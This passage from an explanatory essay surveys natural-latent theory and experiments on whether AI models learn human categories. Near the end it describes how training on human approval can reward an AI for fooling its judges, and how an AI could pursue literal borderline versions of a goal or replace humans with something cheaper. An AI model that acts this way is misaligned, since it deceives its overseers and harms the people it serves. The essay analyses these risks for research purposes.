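| Alice's label, given Bob's | 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits | 0.222 bits |
| Bob's label, given Alice's | 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits | 0.222 bits |

So each label determined about 86% of the information in the other, and the disagreement was within both bounds.

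The test is a useful demonstration of the calculation but weak evidence that different minds find the same clusters. Alice and Bob used the same algorithm on the same flowers and differed only in where they started. Mediation held exactly, because the algorithm assumes that measurements are independent within a cluster, whether or not that is true of real irises. The bounds also leave out any difference between the two models' predictions about new flowers, because Wentworth and Lorell didn't know how to account for it.

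Both runs also received the same four measurements, so the test doesn't show how two minds would come to choose the same features. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that agreement about features would need the same kind of explanation, and so on down to a shared sense of what is near what in space and time. They also say that cluster labels are not rich enough to give the full meaning of even one everyday word.

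They then sketch a richer model for solid objects. A teacup keeps its shape as it moves, so its shape is a natural latent over time. Its path through space is a natural latent over its particles, since they move together. A noun such as "teacup" might refer to a cluster of shapes, and a verb or phrase such as "free fall" to a cluster of paths. The model explains where the points in thingspace come from but leaves open which features of a shape should serve as the axes.

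A month later, *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* examined when two minds will divide things into the same categories. A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal reasoner that looks for the shortest computer programs that reproduce its observations. In the example, one inductor points to an unfamiliar drink in a foreign bar, asks for "one of those", and gets what it expected from the bartender, who is also an inductor. Wentworth and Lorell show that this works if the drinks in each category have a natural latent and drinks in different categories share no information. There is then only one way to divide the drinks, because two drinks belong in the same category exactly when they share information. Real drinks of different kinds share some information because they are all liquids in containers, so both inductors have to set aside what they already know about drinks in general. Wentworth and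 Lorell also assume that both inductors have already divided the scene into individual drinks, an assumption they call their "most egregious simplification".

### The theorem for two agents

The most general result so far is in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, September 2025). Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. They ask when someone with one model can be sure that a concept in it has a counterpart in the other. The paper's short reference list doesn't include Yudkowsky.

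Suppose that Alice and Bob both observe two things, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated regions of a gas. Alice's model Mᴬ explains them with a latent Λᴬ, and Bob's model Mᴮ explains them with a latent Λᴮ. The theorem makes two assumptions. The agents agree in their predictions about the observations:

P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ] = P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ]

And each agent's latent satisfies mediation, so that in each model

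P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

Write H(Y | X) for the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = 0, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy:

H(Λᴬ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λᴬ | X₂) = 0

In other words, Alice's latent has to be natural. If she can read it from either region of the gas, the two regions share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the regions share, so it must contain Alice's. Conversely, Bob can choose X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's guarantee has to cover that choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

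Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural. If Alice tracks the temperature of the gas, Bob might track both the temperature and the position of every molecule in the first region, and his latent would still contain Alice's concept. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same concept in different forms.

The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by ε₁ bits, and each observation alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so ε₁ is 0. One batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the other, so the bias leaves at most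 about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side. But the agents' predictions about the observations must still match exactly, as in the iris test.

This result is much stronger than anything in the earlier posts, but it is conditional. It doesn't show that "dog" is a natural latent, or that a given mind will use the natural latents that exist. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for the second claim, on the grounds that minds with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest summary that still lets them predict. The result also requires Alice and Bob to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, so the dispute over variables remains.

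The theorem also does not guarantee that Alice could find her concept in Bob's model in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner made this point in 2023 with the example of a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains all the information in the original, but is useless to someone who can't decode it. Wentworth fully agreed. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he describes natural latents as a "major foothold" and says that they can settle some questions of clustering, but he lists how minds represent information among the unsolved problems.

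A commenter on that update thought the 2024 post had tried to explain too much at once by treating a particular solid object and a category such as "tree" as the same sort of thing. In Yudkowsky's picture they are clearly different, since an object is a point and a category is a cluster. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, by a researcher who was learning the theory, makes the related complaint that Wentworth and Lorell keep using gases, dogs, teacups and coins as examples and rarely discuss concepts such as friendship, loyalty or goodness.

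## 2022 to 2026: do AI systems learn the clusters that humans use?

Yudkowsky himself doubts that AI systems will share human concepts. His 2022 *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* gives reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, he writes that an AI doesn't think in the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought that little inside the language model GPT-3 would translate into comprehensible human thinking, even if people could work out what its numbers represented.

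Wentworth quoted this passage in his June 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, where he looked for the one difference in belief behind most of his other disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky "basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis". Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view about a 10 to 20% chance of being right.

The practical consequences depend on how long the description of a human concept would be in an AI's own ontology, the set of concepts in which it models the world. If the description is accurate and fairly short, people could in principle give the AI instructions, inspect its thinking or give it human goals. If it is enormously long, even an AI with the goal of keeping humans around would use its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fits that concept but needs fewer resources. Wentworth wrote that a 99%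 chance of doom would be reasonable in that case.

### Reflective concepts

Yudkowsky replied the next day with a more moderate view. He expected some overlap on "the purely predictive aspects of the natural world", and said he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap on concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them as well as the environment.

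His example is the concept "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. It might sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict them. He grants that the concept might be general enough for the AI to have a counterpart. But he considers human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

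Yudkowsky also worried that machine learning can't reliably aim an AI at a goal its builders choose, even if the goal has a short enough translation. He guessed that this worry accounted for more of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth doubted that, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either.

The 2008 post is consistent with this reply, since Yudkowsky makes no claim there about which minds will use the clusters he describes. An AI that studies animals has the same reason as people to notice that feathers, beaks and eggs go together. But it could differ from people in which explanations it finds easy or hard. Representing this difference in thingspace would mean adding a dimension for the observer's response. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Unnatural Categories* that people's values determine some boundaries.

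The 2022 statement is harder to reconcile with the post. If birds form a dense cluster, representing that cluster would help a system predict animals, and a system that represents it has at least some thoughts that aren't alien. A reader of the 2024 exchange noticed the gap between the two statements, but cautioned that Yudkowsky had called the list a rant and was unhappy with it. Another reader objected that an AI with no way to translate human concepts couldn't learn from human science books and would need a long time to rediscover everything by experiment.

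It isn't always clear which concepts are reflective. One reader listed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective. But whether someone says a couple was ever married can depend on how much weight they give to religion and law. After an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say the couple had never been married, while a secular neighbour says they had.

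An AI also has a reason to learn humans' reflective concepts, because they are facts about humans. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that anything that predicts people well will probably represent their values explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Wentworth made a similar point when he answered Yudkowsky about a year and a half after the exchange. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as humans do. But he suggested, without being confident of it, that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that models humans. If so, people could use the concept to direct an AI, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it.

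Wentworth added that the first uses he has in mind for a strong AI, in science and engineering, shouldn't require many reflective concepts. He had also come to doubt that corrigibility is a reflective concept. Yudkowsky explains corrigibility by having an AI imagine that it is building another AI while prone to mistakes, and ask how it would want that AI to behave. This explanation is reflective, but Wentworth thinks the same behaviour may also have a non-reflective description. Similarly, "the number I am thinking of" depends on the speaker, but if that number is 7, it can also be described without mentioning the speaker.

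His answer weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't refute it, because an AI might predict people by other means. One reply under the 2024 post described a hypothetical AI that models the world as quantum fields. Its model would contain humans and everything they think, but the AI would never use a human concept to reach a conclusion. Someone who wanted to give it a human goal would have to specify the goal in terms of quantum fields. Nobody in the exchange expected a real AI to work this way. Experiments can partly answer how far real systems depart from human concepts.

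### Language models and human categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested an idea close to the one in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's, along with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions. For each of more than 40 models, they used a standard algorithm to sort these points into as many clusters as there were human categories.

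They compared the clusters with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Every model did better than chance. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the points at a model's input and about 0.55 at its best internal layer. Model size mattered little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

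The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with the human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. In Yudkowsky's picture, the models would have the clusters of birds and furniture roughly right but not the brightness within them. The test is crude, though, because the point for the word "bird" need not lie at the centre of the birds. It also doesn't show which birds a model would call typical if asked.

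In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI systems group objects as people do. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 about 4.7 million sets of three objects, drawn from 1,854 common objects, and asked them to pick the odd one out. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions and Gemini received pictures. People had already done the same task.

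The experiment also gives evidence about which dimensions a mind uses, because nobody chose them in advance. Du and colleagues gave each object a score on 66 dimensions and adjusted the scores until they predicted the choices. They then labelled each dimension, for example as "animal-related", based on the objects that scored highest on it. Of the 66 dimensions, 31 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. When they used the scores to sort objects into 18 familiar categories, they got 83% right with ChatGPT-3.5's scores, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's, compared with about 10% by chance.

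People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, which neither model had. The models divided some groups more finely, with a dimension for vegetables where people had a broader one for food. A correlation of 0.4 is also a fairly low threshold for calling two dimensions the same.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how similar pairs of things are. The structure of their ratings was close to that of human ratings, but the models had difficulty reproducing how ratings varied from person to person.

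These results show that language models have learned many human categories, but they are weak evidence that those categories are natural. The models learned from human writing, so they could have copied the categories from the way people use words. They would probably have learned an arbitrary category too if people wrote about it often enough.

### Do pictures and text lead to the same concepts?

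Systems that learn from pictures are a better check, although people still choose what to photograph. These systems agree with humans in some cases but not others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), which reports research at Google DeepMind, gives an example in which people and vision models are asked to choose the odd one out of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most of the models choose the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

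The researchers then trained a vision model on human odd-one-out choices, used it to produce millions more choices about a million images, and trained other models on those. The retrained models agreed with people much more often, and became better at learning a new category from a single image and at handling unfamiliar kinds of images. The original models hadn't found the human clusters unaided, which counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis. But learning those clusters helped the models with other tasks, as one would expect if the clusters reflect something in the world.

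*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* gives modest support to the hypothesis. The study broke down the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and checked which dimensions recurred across models. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices, slightly more than the 37% predicted by the other half. Guessing would get 33%.

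In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed a bolder claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that as neural networks improve, they converge on one representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten pictures, and found more matches with better language models.

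Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that this agreement is coarse. On the original 1,024 pictures, an average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. When they searched 15 million pictures, the average fell to 0.08. Two vision models or two language models still shared between 3.5 and 6.2 neighbours in the larger collections.

A small collection may contain only one other car, which is then the nearest match for both models. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, agreement between the models stayed steady as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise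 the details differently.

Their evidence leaves room for some finer agreement. With long captions, they compared how models arrange the pictures within a single category. Agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of the level among vision models, higher than the 51 to 58% for the arrangement of all the pictures together. The 2008 post was also mostly about broad categories. A vision model and a language model can both have a cluster for birds but place different birds nearest to a given robin.

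Researchers also disagree about whether better models agree more. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the 2024 trend when reasoning and knowledge tests are used to measure their ability. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) that the trend depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, 0.66 for detailed captions written by people, and 0.59 after a language model had cut those detailed captions to a tenth of their length.

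This restores support for the trend but not for the claim of one shared representation. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so they measured the same coarse agreement. Their best pairs of separately trained vision and language models shared only a little over three neighbours in ten, compared with about five for two models of the same kind.

Models can also be similar for reasons other than the world they learn about. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. The untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612, so networks that have learned nothing can look alike because their designs are alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for effects like this and found little evidence that the overall arrangement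 converges as models grow, though models still shared local neighbourhoods.

The best recent evidence for convergence is an experiment that moves concepts between models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a single rotation that would line up one model's directions with another's, fitting it on some words and testing it on others.

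In one test, Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the activity of a vision model. The vision model then answered "elephant" when given a photograph of a dog. Because the vision model had been trained on pictures paired with text, they also tried 19 image classifiers trained without text. They fitted the rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. The direction from the language model raised the score of the right class above almost all the rest, and directions from the classifiers could also steer the language model.

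The rotation worked for classes that weren't used to fit it, which is hard to explain unless text and pictures lead to similar relations between classes. But people had chosen the classifiers' 1,000 classes and labelled the training pictures. The experiment shows that models arrange human categories in similar ways. It doesn't show whether the classifiers would have found those categories without labels.

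### Actions and reactions

Nearly all these experiments are about objects and their names. They count against the 2022 statement, read literally, but they can't settle the disagreement as it stood in 2024, because Yudkowsky also expected overlap on concepts that help predict the natural world. Testing his prediction about actions and reflective concepts requires different evidence.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on questions that people had already answered. Some questions were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Others were about movement, such as how much people experience a flower by moving their torso. The rest were about neither, such as how exciting a word is or how easily people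 can picture what it refers to.

For each model and type of rating, the study tested whether the model's ratings matched a person's as closely as another person's did. In 16 of 28 comparisons on questions unrelated to the senses or movement, it found no evidence that the model's ratings matched less closely. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that concepts about actions would match less well. A simpler explanation is that the models have no bodies, and other sources of information might narrow the gap. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on questions about vision.

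The questions about excitement and mental pictures come closest to reflective concepts, since the answers depend on the mind of the person answering. The models did best on these questions, and GPT-4 showed no shortfall on any of the seven types of rating in this group. But the instructions for excitement were to rate how exciting "human beings think each word is". A good score therefore shows that a model can predict human reactions, as Wentworth expected, but not that it has a similar concept for its own processing, which is where Yudkowsky expected the difference. Ratings of single words also don't test complex concepts such as corrigibility or a person's values as a whole.

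### Having a concept and pursuing it

An AI with every human concept might still not pursue what people value. To predict people well, an AI needs a concept of what they consider good, and also a concept of things that look good to them but are bad, because it has to predict their mistakes. If its builders train it by rewarding whatever people approve of, they also reward bad things that fool the people judging. The training then favours "what people will approve of" over "good", although the AI has both concepts. A reply under Wentworth's post gave a human example, the exam advice to guess which answer the graders will mark as correct instead of taking the question literally.

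The commenter who expected AIs to have explicit representations of human values saw little reason for those representations to resemble the AIs' own values. Murphy and Brostow's experiment is a small example of the difference between representing something and valuing it. Their "elephant" direction changes a model's description of what it is shown, but doesn't give the model a goal involving elephants.

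A shared concept could still help researchers who had a separate way of setting an AI's goals. Wentworth has hopes for one such method, "retargeting the search", in which researchers find the part of a trained system that searches for plans and give it a new target expressed in the system's own concepts. This works only if the system contains a concept close enough to the one people mean and researchers can find it.

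A concept used as an AI's goal also has to match the human concept more closely than one used in conversation. Two people can talk about birds for years without discovering that they disagree about a strange borderline case. Like Yudkowsky's paperclip maker, an AI that tries to produce as many "birds" as possible may seek out such cases.
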